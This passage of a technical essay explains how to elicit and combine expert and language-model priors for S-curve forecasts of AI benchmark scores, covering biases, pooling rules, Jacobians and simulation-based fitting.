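The analyst fits a normal curve to the expert's first placement of chips, with a mean of 54% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. He tells her that this curve gives the average a 5% chance of being below 45% and a 5% chance of being above 63%. She thinks 5% is too high for the first and too low for the second, so she moves two chips upwards. The new curve has a mean of 55.8% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, and it gives the average an 8% chance of being above 63%. They repeat this until she accepts the curve.

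Chips express small probabilities crudely. An expert who sees a 2% chance that the average stays below 40% has no chip small enough to represent it, so the tail of the prior comes from the type of curve the analyst chose. For a ceiling, where the tail may matter a great deal, it is better to ask directly about the unlikely values.

*Proposal for a Five-Step Method* reports a trial of such software with nine university-educated adults. In one version, they placed all 20 chips before they saw a fitted curve. In the other, they placed at least seven, and the curve changed with every chip. Five of the seven people who compared the two versions preferred the second. All nine accepted the final curve as an accurate representation of their beliefs, although three had not understood what the chips meant in at least one version. Acceptance is therefore rather weak evidence that a curve matches an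 expert's beliefs, and reading back a few probabilities in words is a useful extra check.

The full method keeps only the mean from the chips, and the expert then gives reasonable lower and upper bounds on that mean. To get a spread from the bounds, the program fits a curve to 120 numbers, made up of the mean repeated 100 times and each bound repeated 10 times. If the bounds are symmetrical, they end up about 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, so the program treats them as roughly a 99% interval. An expert who had a 90% interval in mind would get a prior only two thirds as wide as she intended. The facilitator should always state the probability that goes with a bound.

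### Anchoring, overconfidence and exponential growth

In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Falconer, Frank and colleagues warn in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that a facilitator who mentions a likely mean can anchor the expert's estimate in the same way. In a session on Ledger-400, the analyst can show the expert the existing scores but should not share his own extrapolation until she has answered.

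The bins can also influence the answer. Falconer and colleagues describe a tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories the facilitator offers. Ten bins covering scores from 0 to 100% would therefore tend to produce a wider prior than ten bins covering 40% to 70%. Letting the expert set the range first reduces this problem, though her range may be too narrow.

Experts' intervals are usually too narrow. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value. If the errors are normal and centred on zero, an interval with 65% coverage extends 0.93 standard deviations either side of the estimate and one with 95% coverage extends 1.96, so the analyst would have to make the stated intervals 2.1 times as wide. For the revised curve above, this would widen the 90% interval from 47–64% to 38–73%. This corrects for the worst result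 cited, so an expert who did well on the practice questions needs a smaller correction.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Sagaria, in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), asked people to extend exponentially growing series by intuition and often found that two thirds of the answers were below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to the participants beforehand did not help.

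The lower part of an S-curve is almost exponential, so people forecasting benchmark scores can make the same error. On the curve with a 90% ceiling discussed earlier, scores rise from 1.0% to 4.3% and then to 16.4% with successive tenfold increases in compute. Someone who expects the second increase to add as many points as the first would predict 7.6%. Asking by what factor the score will grow may help, but only below the midpoint. Near the ceiling, someone who keeps adding the same number of points will overestimate the score.

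### How experts have done on AI benchmarks

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting) has repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. Later problem sets may be harder, but the institute expects the best score for 2026 to be at least 33%.

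The miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter on the institute's post noted that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A forecast of 14% is about two problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. Given that chance and the many models competing for the top score, luck could account for part of the result.

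A paper the institute published in September 2025 had found that both experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

In April and May 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast what the record would be by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos with a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

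A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between late April and December implies a doubling time of about seven months. With the doubling time of 4.3 months that the reanalysis of METR's data found for 50% horizons, the record would reach nearly 6 hours by December. The experts also gave 2030 as the year by which an 8-hour horizon had a 50% chance. Together, their two medians imply that after 2026 the horizon would take at least 29 months to double. Some experts may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, and the medians may come from different people. But people who underestimate exponential growth would also be expected to give answers like these, so an analyst in an interview should show the expert the doubling times that her answers imply.

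The AI Digest survey did better. AI Futures Project describes its aggregate, the median of 413 participants' medians, as about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. Epoch AI judged the same survey mostly accurate, so the two assessments are not independent evidence. Progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was faster than the aggregate forecast. But one of the most accurate participants did worst on SWE-bench Verified because he had expected too much progress, and two others did worst on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, for the same reason.

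The participants chose to enter a public contest on AI progress, and their median forecast for when AI would be better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. They may therefore have expected faster progress than the institute's panel did, which could explain the difference between the two records, although the two surveys also covered different benchmarks.

Since some forecasts were too low and others about right, the record supports widening a prior more clearly than shifting it. Suppose a panel's last five one-year forecasts missed by 1.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 logits, where positive numbers mean models did better than expected. (A forecast of 14% and a result of 33% is a miss of 1.1.) The average miss is 0.3, with a standard error of 0.25, so the panel may have no lasting bias. But individual misses vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.56. An analyst who corrected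 for both the average miss and the spread would raise a new forecast of 50% to 57% and give it a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. If the panel had stated a standard deviation of 7 points, widening the forecast would matter more than raising it.

In a more elaborate version described by Falconer and colleagues, Perälä and colleagues train a statistical model on an expert's past errors and use it to correct the expert's new answers. This method requires a record of past answers, which few AI experts have.

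This kind of correction belongs in forecasts for a given date, where errors may come from spending or training methods as well as from the slope. An analyst who asks about scores at a stated level of effective compute should not automatically apply the whole correction to the slope, and should not apply any of it to the ceiling.

### SHELF, Delphi and Cooke's method

An analyst can let several experts discuss their answers or combine the answers by formula. *Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes three established protocols, including SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework) and the Delphi method. In SHELF, experts each give a distribution and then meet, and a facilitator leads them towards a single one. In the Delphi method, experts answer in rounds without needing to meet. Between rounds, each sees anonymous feedback from the others and may revise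 their answers.

Cooke's method keeps the experts' disagreement and weights the experts by performance. Each expert answers a set of test questions, and the analyst calculates two scores from the answers. Calibration is high if the true values fall inside the expert's intervals about as often as they should, and information is high if the intervals are narrow. The combined prior is an average of the experts' distributions, weighted by these scores. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the true value for only five of ten questions gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts.

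Cooke's method has the largest body of evidence. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reanalysed 33 studies, weighting experts by their performance on some test questions and checking the combined distributions on the others. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a score combining calibration and information. Much of the advantage came from narrower distributions, and calibration on the held-out questions was worse than with equal weights. It is not clear that narrower distributions justify worse calibration for a ceiling that nobody will observe for years.

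Rowe and Wright (2001) found in a review that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equal in two. Few studies compare SHELF directly with other methods. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2021) compared it with Cooke's method and equal weights, and SHELF did best, but they used only one clinical trial, which is too little to settle which method is better.

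The practical differences between Cooke's method, SHELF and Delphi may matter more for AI forecasts. Cooke's method needs test questions whose answers the experts don't already know, which rules out many benchmark scores because people who follow AI remember them. Unpublished results from small models would work if the analyst can get them. SHELF's group discussion exposes misunderstandings, but a senior or confident participant can dominate it. Delphi helps prevent this by keeping answers anonymous. For Ledger-400, a reasonable compromise is to collect private answers, hold a discussion, let everyone revise in private, and keep both sets of answers.

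### Two experts who disagree about a ceiling

Suppose that after the discussion, one expert still puts the ceiling at 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and another puts it at 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The analyst can average their densities or multiply them:

average: p(c) = w₁p₁(c) + w₂p₂(c)

product: p(c) ∝ p₁(c)^w₁ · p₂(c)^w₂

Statisticians call these the linear and the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool of normal distributions is also normal. Its precision (one divided by the variance) is w₁/σ₁² + w₂/σ₂², and its mean is the average of the two means, weighted by those terms. With weights of one half, the precision is 556 + 5,000 = 5,556, which gives a standard deviation of 0.013.

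| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the ceiling is above 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weights of ½ | 0.875 | 0.078 | 50% |
| Product, weights of ½ | 0.935 | 0.013 | almost 100% |
| Product, weights of 1 | 0.935 | 0.009 | almost 100% |

The average of the two experts' distributions has peaks at 0.80 and 0.95, with almost no probability between them. Neither expert considers its mean of 0.875 likely, so the analyst should report the whole distribution, not just the mean. Reporting only the median of survey participants' medians hides the same kind of disagreement.

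The product has a single narrow peak close to the second expert's estimate, because she claimed more certainty. The first expert would give a ceiling of 0.935 or more a chance of about one in 300,000. Although the two experts disagree strongly, the resulting prior is almost as narrow as the second expert's, and with weights of 1 it is slightly narrower.

Multiplying the experts' distributions with weights of 1 gives exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule under three strict conditions: the experts' errors are independent, their stated uncertainties are accurate, and the analyst starts from a flat prior. Zou and Liu (2026) restate this classical result in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* Two accountants who had each audited a different random sample of tasks might come close to meeting these conditions. But if the experts share a bias, adding more of them makes the product narrower around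 the wrong value.

The example clearly does not meet these conditions. The estimates differ by 0.15, but if both experts had described their uncertainty correctly, the difference would have a standard deviation of only 0.032. A gap that large would arise by chance about twice in a million cases. Either at least one expert is overconfident or they answered different questions. For example, the second expert may have given a ceiling for the sound tasks only, leaving out the faulty ones.

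Weights that add up to 1 suit experts who have largely the same evidence and give similar answers. If two such experts both say 0.90 ± 0.03, the product of their distributions with weights of ½ is also 0.90 ± 0.03. Weights of 1 would shrink the standard deviation to 0.021, even though the second expert adds little evidence.

Averaging the experts' distributions is the defensible choice when they have rival explanations and the analyst can't tell who is right. One expert may think that models will never be able to process illegible receipts, while the other expects better image processing to solve the problem. The average then has two peaks, which represent two possible futures. The experts' performance on test questions could justify weighting them unequally.

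### Language models as experts

A language model can supply a prior for any parameter in seconds, and several groups have tested whether such priors are any good. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) described a prediction task to a language model in 100 different wordings. Each time, they asked for a mean and standard deviation for every coefficient of a linear model, then averaged the 100 resulting distributions. They tested this on one artificial dataset and five clinical ones, using GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo and a version of DeepSeek-R1.

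For each dataset, a prior from at least one of the models gave better predictions than a standard normal prior. Priors from all three models helped to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, and the researchers reached the same peak accuracy 220 days earlier in their study. However, the standard normal prior contains almost no information, and a statistician could often choose a better one without a language model.

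Zou and Liu tested model-supplied priors against a harder baseline, the best of several standard methods that adapt to the data. On 18 outside problems with 20 observations each, centring the prior on the model's estimates helped on six (by 1.7% to 7.4%), made little difference on eight, and hurt on four (by 8.8% to 57%).

Selby and colleagues compared priors from language models with those of six psychologists, who had been asked about typical effect sizes and correlations in their fields. The models' priors for correlations had little in common with the psychologists', and telling a model to act as a particular kind of expert made no noticeable difference. In another test, the models gave priors for December weather in 25 cities. Many of these priors conflicted so strongly with the weather records that a handful of real observations was more useful.

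The models' stated uncertainty is much less accurate than that of human experts. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked 11 models 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, and more reasoning did not consistently improve this. Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the problem by using 30% of the questions to measure how far the true values lay from the estimates, relative to the width of the intervals, and then widening the remaining intervals to match. An analyst could do the same for forecasts with enough similar past questions.

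Asking a language model the same question repeatedly doesn't produce a panel of independent experts. Zou and Liu found that errors correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, differently worded prompts and models from two companies. At a correlation of 0.95, 20 answers carry only as much information as 1.05 independent ones. Multiplying the 20 distributions together, each with a weight of 1, would count them as independent and make the standard deviation less than a quarter of what it should be.

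Much of the shared error arose because the models tended to report the effect of each variable on its own, when the question was about its effect with the other variables held fixed. A model asked for the slope of a benchmark curve might similarly give the rise in published scores, which includes gains from better training recipes, instead of the effect of compute alone.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the forecasting panel of the same name, gives the language model a narrower task. The prior comes from the quantity's numerical history if a reliable one exists, and otherwise from the language model. The model then reads one piece of evidence at a time and gives the parameters of a likelihood for each. The program keeps only one item from each group that shares a source, then multiplies the prior and the remaining likelihoods in a fixed formula based on Bayes'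 rule.

On a diagnostic subset of the questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.184 when the model read all the evidence and forecast directly, and 0.088 with this method. Without the step that removes shared sources, the gap was 0.158. Chen and colleagues' method also beat a plain average of distributions, which fits the rule that multiplication works for separate pieces of evidence. Their benchmark mixed forecasts with questions about facts that a web search can find, so the improvement may differ for forecasts of benchmark scores several years ahead.

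In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six language models could forecast scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026. The models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. All six also predicted dates that were too late, by an average of 5 to 36 months depending on the model. It is therefore doubtful that a language model would correct for human experts who underestimate progress.

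A model may also do well on any such test by recalling its training data. Selby and colleagues showed three models single rows from 11 datasets without column names, and GPT-3.5 identified six of the datasets. They ran this check for a separate experiment on filling in missing values, but priors for well-known datasets carry the same risk. AutoElicit guarded against it by using private infection data, and Chen and colleagues did so by using models whose training data ended before the dates of the questions.

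Zou and Liu tested their model's prior on 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the model's training had ended. With 20 observations, the prior reduced the error by 5.8% relative to the best standard method, but with 100 it had no advantage. The model could not have memorised those sales, but it could have learned from older data that larger houses cost more. Wu and colleagues found only modest differences in results between events before and after their models' training cutoffs, so memory alone doesn't explain their results.

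A language model is likely to have seen past benchmark scores in its training data, because they appear in many papers, news stories and company announcements. If an analyst asks a model trained in mid-2026 to forecast scores for December 2025, its accuracy is not evidence of how well it will forecast scores for 2028. Analysts can test its forecasting only on questions that resolve after its training data end.

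Memory causes a second problem even when the question is about the future. Suppose a benchmark's published scores determine the slope with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a language model trained on those scores gives a prior that reflects them perfectly. If the analyst then fits the curve to the same scores, he counts them twice, and the standard deviation falls to 0.14 without any new data. Human experts know the published scores too, so for both kinds of expert the analyst has to decide whether the prior should describe beliefs before or after those scores. If the prior already reflects the scores, he should leave them out of the fit.

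## Calculating a prior from a few answers

The interviews leave the analyst with a few scores at stated levels of compute, but an S-curve needs a joint prior for its slope k, midpoint m and ceiling c. If he has as many answers as parameters, he can usually solve for the parameters with a little algebra. (Fitting a prior when no such solution exists comes next.)

### Solving for the curve

Suppose an expert expects models trained with 10^26 operations of effective compute to average 40% on a benchmark, and models trained with 10^27 to average 70%. For any given ceiling, the S-curve becomes a straight line on this scale:

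z = ln(score / (c − score)) = k(x − m)

Two points determine a line, so

k = (z₂ − z₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

m = x₁ − z₁/k

With a ceiling of 95%, z₁ is ln(0.40/0.55) = −0.32 and z₂ is ln(0.70/0.25) = 1.03, which gives a slope of 1.35 and a midpoint at 10^26.24 operations. With a ceiling of 75%, the slope is 2.51 and the midpoint 10^25.95. Both curves match the expert's answers exactly, but at 10^28 operations the first predicts 87% and the second 75%. The analyst therefore needs a third answer, as with Ledger-400.

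Suppose she says 85% for 10^28. An exact solution exists when the three levels of compute are equally spaced, because the reciprocal of the score has a simple form:

1/score = 1/c + (1/c) · exp(−k(x − m))

As compute grows, the reciprocal falls towards 1/c, and each tenfold increase divides the remaining distance by the same factor, e^k. Writing u for 1/score,

k = ln((u₁ − u₂) / (u₂ − u₃))

1/c = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

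The reciprocals of her answers are 2.500, 1.429 and 1.176, which give a slope of 1.45, a ceiling of 91% and a midpoint at 10^26.17. If the levels are unevenly spaced, the analyst can try different ceilings, fitting the curve to the first two answers each time, until it also passes through the third.

The same formulas work for a loss curve, with the losses in place of the reciprocals. The losses of 2.56, 2.18 and 2.01 calculated earlier for successive tenfold increases in parameters and tokens give a floor of 1.87. Dividing k by ln 10 gives the exponent, 0.35.

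The ceiling is very sensitive to the third answer. If the expert had said 80% instead of 85%, the ceiling would be 82%, and if she had said 90%, it would be 102%.

### From answers to a joint prior

The expert is also uncertain about each score. Suppose her 90% intervals are 35–45%, 65–75% and 79–89%, which correspond to standard deviations of about 3 points. The analyst draws one score from each distribution, solves for the curve, and repeats this thousands of times. The resulting collection of ceilings, slopes and midpoints is the joint prior. Here are five possible draws:

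| Score at 10^26 | Score at 10^27 | Score at 10^28 | Ceiling | Slope | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 73% | 80% | 81% | 2.13 | 10^25.97 |
| 37% | 72% | 84% | 87% | 1.89 | 10^26.15 |
| 38% | 70% | 87% | 94% | 1.46 | 10^26.26 |
| 43% | 69% | 86% | 98% | 1.12 | 10^26.22 |
| 39% | 67% | 88% | 104% | 1.10 | 10^26.47 |

Curves with higher ceilings tend to have gentler slopes. If the analyst draws the three scores independently, the correlation between ceiling and slope is about −0.87 under a linear approximation.

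Hartmann and colleagues warn that giving each parameter an independent prior often produces an unreasonable joint prior. In this example, if the analyst kept the spread of each parameter but ignored the correlations, the implied score at 10^27 would have a standard deviation of about 8 points, although the expert said 3.

### Answers that no valid S-curve fits

The last draw in the table has a ceiling above 100%. A quick check catches such draws without solving for the curve. On an S-curve with a ceiling of 100%, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of success by the same factor; with a lower ceiling, the factor shrinks with each step. From 40% to 70%, the odds rise from 2:3 to 7:3, a factor of 3.5. Another factor of 3.5 would give 89.1%, so any third score above that implies a ceiling above 100%.

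With independent draws, about 17% of the triples fail this check. The analyst can discard them, which in this example changes each score's average by less than a point. Resetting their ceilings to 100% would be worse, because it would put a 17% probability on a ceiling of exactly 100%, which the expert never suggested.

If her median answers fail the check, the analyst should go back to her. Answers of 40%, 70% and 90% aren't absurd. She may want to lower the last figure, or she may expect a rise that an S-curve of this form can't describe. If so, the analyst should change the curve.

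Answers can also imply a falling curve. If the standard deviations were 10 points instead of 3, about one pair in 60 would have a lower score at 10^27 than at 10^26. School test designers, who use S-curves to relate a pupil's ability to the chance of answering a question correctly, dealt with this problem decades ago. Tsutakawa and Lin (1986), in *Bayesian Estimation of Item Response Curves*, put a prior on the chances of success at two ability levels and allowed only pairs in which the second is higher. Benesse (2012), a Japanese education company, recommends choosing ability levels that represent familiar groups, such as the average of all eighth-graders.

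For a curve with three parameters, *Prior distribution for item response curves* (1993) uses an ordered Dirichlet distribution, which divides the range from 0 to 100% into random gaps so that the scores are always in the right order. However, this fixes the correlations between the scores. If two scores have means of 40% and 70%, their correlation is 0.53 whatever the expert thinks. The distribution also doesn't keep the ceiling below 100%, since scores of 40%, 70% and 90% are in the right order but can imply a higher ceiling.

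### Change of variables and the Jacobian

The analyst can sample from the prior by drawing a set of answers and solving for the curve's parameters. To write the prior as a formula, the analyst also has to include the Jacobian, which accounts for how converting answers to parameters stretches or compresses the scale.

If an expert considers every score from 0 to 100% equally likely, scores between 49.5% and 50.5% have a probability of 1%, and so do scores between 98.5% and 99.5%. In log-odds, the interval around 50% is 0.04 wide and the one around 99% is 1.11 wide. The density, or probability per unit of log-odds, is therefore 28 times lower around 99%, because the same probability is spread over 28 times the width. The Jacobian is the factor that corrects for this stretching. With two parameters, it compares areas instead of widths.

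For two answers s₁ and s₂ and a fixed ceiling, the change-of-variables formula is

p(k, m) = p(s₁, s₂) · k(x₂ − x₁) · w₁ · w₂, where w = s(1 − s/c)

Everything after p(s₁, s₂) is the Jacobian. With a ceiling of 95%, it equals 0.058 at the slope of 1.35 and midpoint of 10^26.24 found earlier, and 0.017 at the same midpoint with a slope of 5. If the expert finds the scores on both curves equally plausible, the prior density should be 3.4 times lower for the steeper curve, because its score at 10^27 is so close to the ceiling that large changes in the slope hardly affect it. Leaving out the Jacobian would give too much probability to steep curves.

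### Flat on a parameter, lopsided on scores

The stretching also explains why the wide priors of Ge and colleagues implied so much about the curve. Flat priors can also imply a lot about a curve. *Functional Uniform Priors for Nonlinear Modelling* (Bornkamp, 2011) considers the curve exp(−θx) for x between 0 and 10. A flat prior on θ from 0 to 5 covers nearly all the possible shapes, but puts most of its probability on curves that drop almost at once. By x = 1, 86% of curves drawn from this prior have lost more than half their height.

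The excess loss in a power law follows this same curve when x is the logarithm of the input. A flat prior on the exponent between 0 and 1 therefore has implications that few people who choose a flat prior intend. It implies a 50% chance that a hundredfold increase in the input removes more than 90% of the excess loss, and only a 15% chance that the increase removes less than half.

If an S-curve's slope has a flat prior from 0 to 5 and its midpoint a flat prior from 10^24 to 10^30, the chance that the score at 10^27 is between 10% and 90% of the ceiling is only 43%. It would be 80% if all scores up to the ceiling were equally likely. *Logistic regression models* (Newman, Villa and King, 2025) instead starts with a flat distribution for a probability and works out the prior needed to produce it. The log-odds must have a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of 1.8, far narrower than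 the 10 that Ge and colleagues used for each parameter. But this determines the distribution of only one score, and Newman and colleagues point out that infinitely many combinations of priors for the separate coefficients would produce it.

Bornkamp solves this by spreading the prior evenly over the shapes of the curve. He measures how far apart two curves are across the range of x and gives equal probability to equally large regions of curves. The result doesn't depend on how the analyst writes the formula, but it does depend on the range. A prior that spreads curves evenly between 10^22 and 10^26 operations could spread them very unevenly at 10^28. Such a prior contains no knowledge about AI, but it is a reasonable default for a parameter that no expert can judge.

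### Conditional-means priors

Bedrick, Christensen and Johnson established this approach for regression models in 1996 with their conditional-means prior. It applies to models such as logistic regression, in which the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of the inputs. The analyst picks as many combinations of inputs as there are unknown weights, and the expert gives a distribution for the chance of success at each. Mikkola and colleagues write the vector of weights as b = X⁻¹g(m), where m contains the chances of success, g converts them to log-odds and X lists the inputs. An S-curve with a ceiling of 100% is the case with one input and two weights.

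If the expert's distributions are independent beta distributions, the analyst can add the expert's opinion to the data as imaginary results. The beta(a, b) density is proportional to s^(a−1)(1 − s)^(b−1). The Jacobian contributes another factor of s(1 − s), so the prior is proportional to s^a(1 − s)^b, which is the likelihood of a successes and b failures. *Synthetic Priors* (Polson and Sokolov, 2026) traces this interpretation to I. J. Good's work in 1950.

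Converting an opinion into a number of imaginary tasks helps the analyst judge how strong it is. A score of 40% with a standard deviation of 3 points is equivalent to about 266 imaginary tasks, 106 of them solved. An expert who hears this may decide that she isn't that sure. If the ceiling is below 100%, the analyst can use a beta distribution for the score divided by the ceiling, but the imaginary tasks are then no longer equivalent to real ones.

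Polson and Sokolov reworked the original example, the rubber O-ring seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. At least one seal had failed on 7 of the 23 earlier launches. Their prior set the chance of failure at 80% at 31°F, the temperature on the day of the disaster, and at 10% at 81°F, with each figure given the weight of ten imaginary launches. Under a flat prior, the posterior chance of failure at 31°F was 98.8%, with a 95% interval of 89% to 100%. The elicited prior lowered it to 87.3% and widened the interval to 62% to 99%.

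The 20 imaginary launches counted for almost as much as the 23 real ones, so the lower figure is only as reliable as the engineering judgement behind it. Polson and Sokolov suggest varying the number of imaginary results, starting from zero, to see whether the conclusion changes. An analyst could do the same with an expert's answer about 10^28 operations, which is also far beyond the data.

Their other example, a simulated drug trial with 300 patients, shows that good answers can't make up for a model with the wrong shape. The prior correctly put the placebo response rate at 10%. But the log-odds rose along a straight line in the fitted model and along a curve in the simulation, so the posterior estimate for the placebo was 15.5%, hardly better than the 15.8% from a flat prior.

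### When one error affects several answers

So far, the three scores have been independent, but an expert's errors at different levels of compute are probably correlated, as the third Ledger-400 question allowed for. Suppose the errors in all three answers have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of each answer stays at 3 points, but the prior changes considerably:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8 |
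|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the ceiling | 7.3 points | 4.4 points |
| Standard deviation of the slope | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| Standard deviation of the average of the three scores | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| Draws with a ceiling above 100% | 17% | 2.5% |

Treating the answers as independent overstates the expert's uncertainty about the slope and understates her uncertainty about the curve's overall height. A large share of impossible draws may therefore mean that the analyst has wrongly assumed independence, and he should check this before discarding the draws.

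Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, describes a way to ask about the dependence. The expert first gives her ordinary intervals. The analyst then asks her to suppose that the average at 10^26 turned out to be 45% instead of 40%, and to give a new median for 10^27. Suppose she raises it from 70% to 74%. In log-odds, 45% is 1.64 standard deviations above her original median for 10^26, and 74% is 1.39 standard deviations above her original median for 10^27. The correlation is 1.39/1.64 = 0.85. If she had stayed at 70%, the correlation would be zero.

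Any answer above 74.7% would imply a correlation greater than 1, which is impossible, so with Hosack's method the expert can see the permitted range before she answers. She gives only new medians because new intervals are harder to judge. When she estimates the median score at 10^28, she keeps the assumed score at 10^26 and also assumes one at 10^27, so she never has to forget an earlier assumption.

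To find out how the expert's estimate of the higher score would move, the analyst has to suppose a lower score that differs from her median. The third question for Ledger-400 set the lower score at her median, so her answer shows only how uncertain she would still be about the higher score. The analyst would have to ask the question again with a different lower score.

He can also choose quantities that the expert considers nearly independent. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes how the drug company GSK does this. Experts there often judge either the difference or the ratio between the responses to a drug and to the control, whichever they think is less related to the control response. For a benchmark, the expert could give the score at 10^26 as 40% and the gain from the next tenfold increase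 as 30 points, with standard deviations of 3 and 2 points. Treating these as independent, he can calculate that the score at 10^27 has a standard deviation of 3.6 points and a correlation of 0.83 with the score at 10^26, without asking her to estimate the correlation.

### Describing a curve by its scores

The analyst can go one step further and use the scores themselves as the model's parameters. With a fixed ceiling, the scores at 10^26 and 10^27 determine the whole curve:

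z(x) = z₁ + (z₂ − z₁)(x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁)

score = c / (1 + exp(−z(x)))

This is the same S-curve, so it gives the same forecasts, but its parameters can be much less correlated. The table gives approximate correlations for the two-answer example with a ceiling of 95%, equal standard deviations and independent errors.

| Pair of parameters | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Intercept (the value of z at x = 0) and slope | −0.9998 |
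| Midpoint and slope | 0.30 |
| Scores at 10^26 and 10^27 | 0 |

The intercept describes a model trained with a single operation. A small change in the slope, extended back over 26 powers of ten, changes the intercept greatly, so the two are almost perfectly correlated. With three answers, the midpoint and slope are no longer a safe choice of parameters either, because the ceiling has correlations of about −0.87 with the slope and 0.83 with the midpoint. The three scores are still uncorrelated if the expert's errors are independent, and if her errors are shared, the scores have only the correlation she described.

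Programs that sample from a posterior usually run faster and more reliably when the parameters are not strongly correlated. The analyst can also enter the expert's distributions directly, without a Jacobian, and check for impossible curves simply by comparing scores. New data can still create correlations. If an unexpectedly high result at 10^26 also raises the forecast for 10^28, the prior should allow for that dependence.

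## Fitting a prior by simulation

The algebra in the previous section needs as many answers as the prior has settings. An expert who gives five quantiles for the average score at each of four levels of compute supplies 20 answers. A simple prior for an S-curve may have only six settings: a mean and a standard deviation for each of the slope, the midpoint and the ceiling. Probably no choice of six numbers reproduces all 20 answers exactly, so the analyst has to look for the closest match.

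Some answers also have no formula to invert. If the expert forecasts the best score that any developer will report by the end of 2028, her answer depends on the curve, the compute available, the number of models and the scatter between them. Working back from that answer to a prior is very hard, but simulating the best score from a given prior is easy. The analyst can therefore try a prior, simulate what it predicts and improve it step by step:

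1. Choose starting values for the prior settings.
2. Draw several thousand sets of parameters from that prior.
3. Simulate the observable result for each set, including the scatter between models if the question was about a single model.
4. Summarise the simulated results in the form the expert used, such as a median and two other quantiles, and measure how far they are from her answers.
5. Change the settings in a way that should reduce the mismatch.
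6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the mismatch stops falling.

In one example, the curve has a known ceiling of 90% and a known slope of 1.25. Only the midpoint is uncertain, with a normal prior. The expert gives a median of 54% for the average score at 10^26 operations, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 46% and 62%.

| Round | Mean of the midpoint | Standard deviation (powers of ten) | Simulated quantiles | Sum of squared gaps |
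|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26.00 | 0.50 | 24%, 45%, 66% | 596 |
| 2 | 10^25.70 | 0.50 | 31%, 53%, 72% | 336 |
| 3 | 10^25.70 | 0.20 | 44%, 53%, 62% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10^25.68 | 0.18 | 46%, 54%, 62% | 0.4 |

With one unknown parameter, a formula would have given the same result. But the loop only runs the model forwards, so it works the same way with ten parameters and a complicated question.

### Three ways to measure the mismatch

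Hartmann and colleagues divide the possible results into bins and ask the expert for the probability of each bin. They treat her answers as noisy measurements of the probabilities that the prior implies. The noise follows a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of probabilities that add up to 1:

(p₁, …, pₙ) ~ Dirichlet(αP₁, …, αPₙ)

Here pᵢ is the expert's probability for bin i, Pᵢ is the probability that the prior implies, and α is the precision. The program looks for the prior settings and the α that make her answers most likely. The fitted α then serves as a grade for the match, because it is approximately

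α ≈ (n − 1) / (2 · Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/pᵢ))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Suppose an expert assigns four bins probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A prior that implies 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% has an α of about 14, and one that implies 12%, 38%, 38% and 12% has an α of about 314. In the outer bins, an α of 14 corresponds to typical errors of 10 percentage points and an α of 314 to errors of 2 points.

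If the analyst can calculate gradients, which give the direction in which the match improves fastest, the search can use them. Otherwise, Hartmann and colleagues use general-purpose search programs that only need to evaluate the match.

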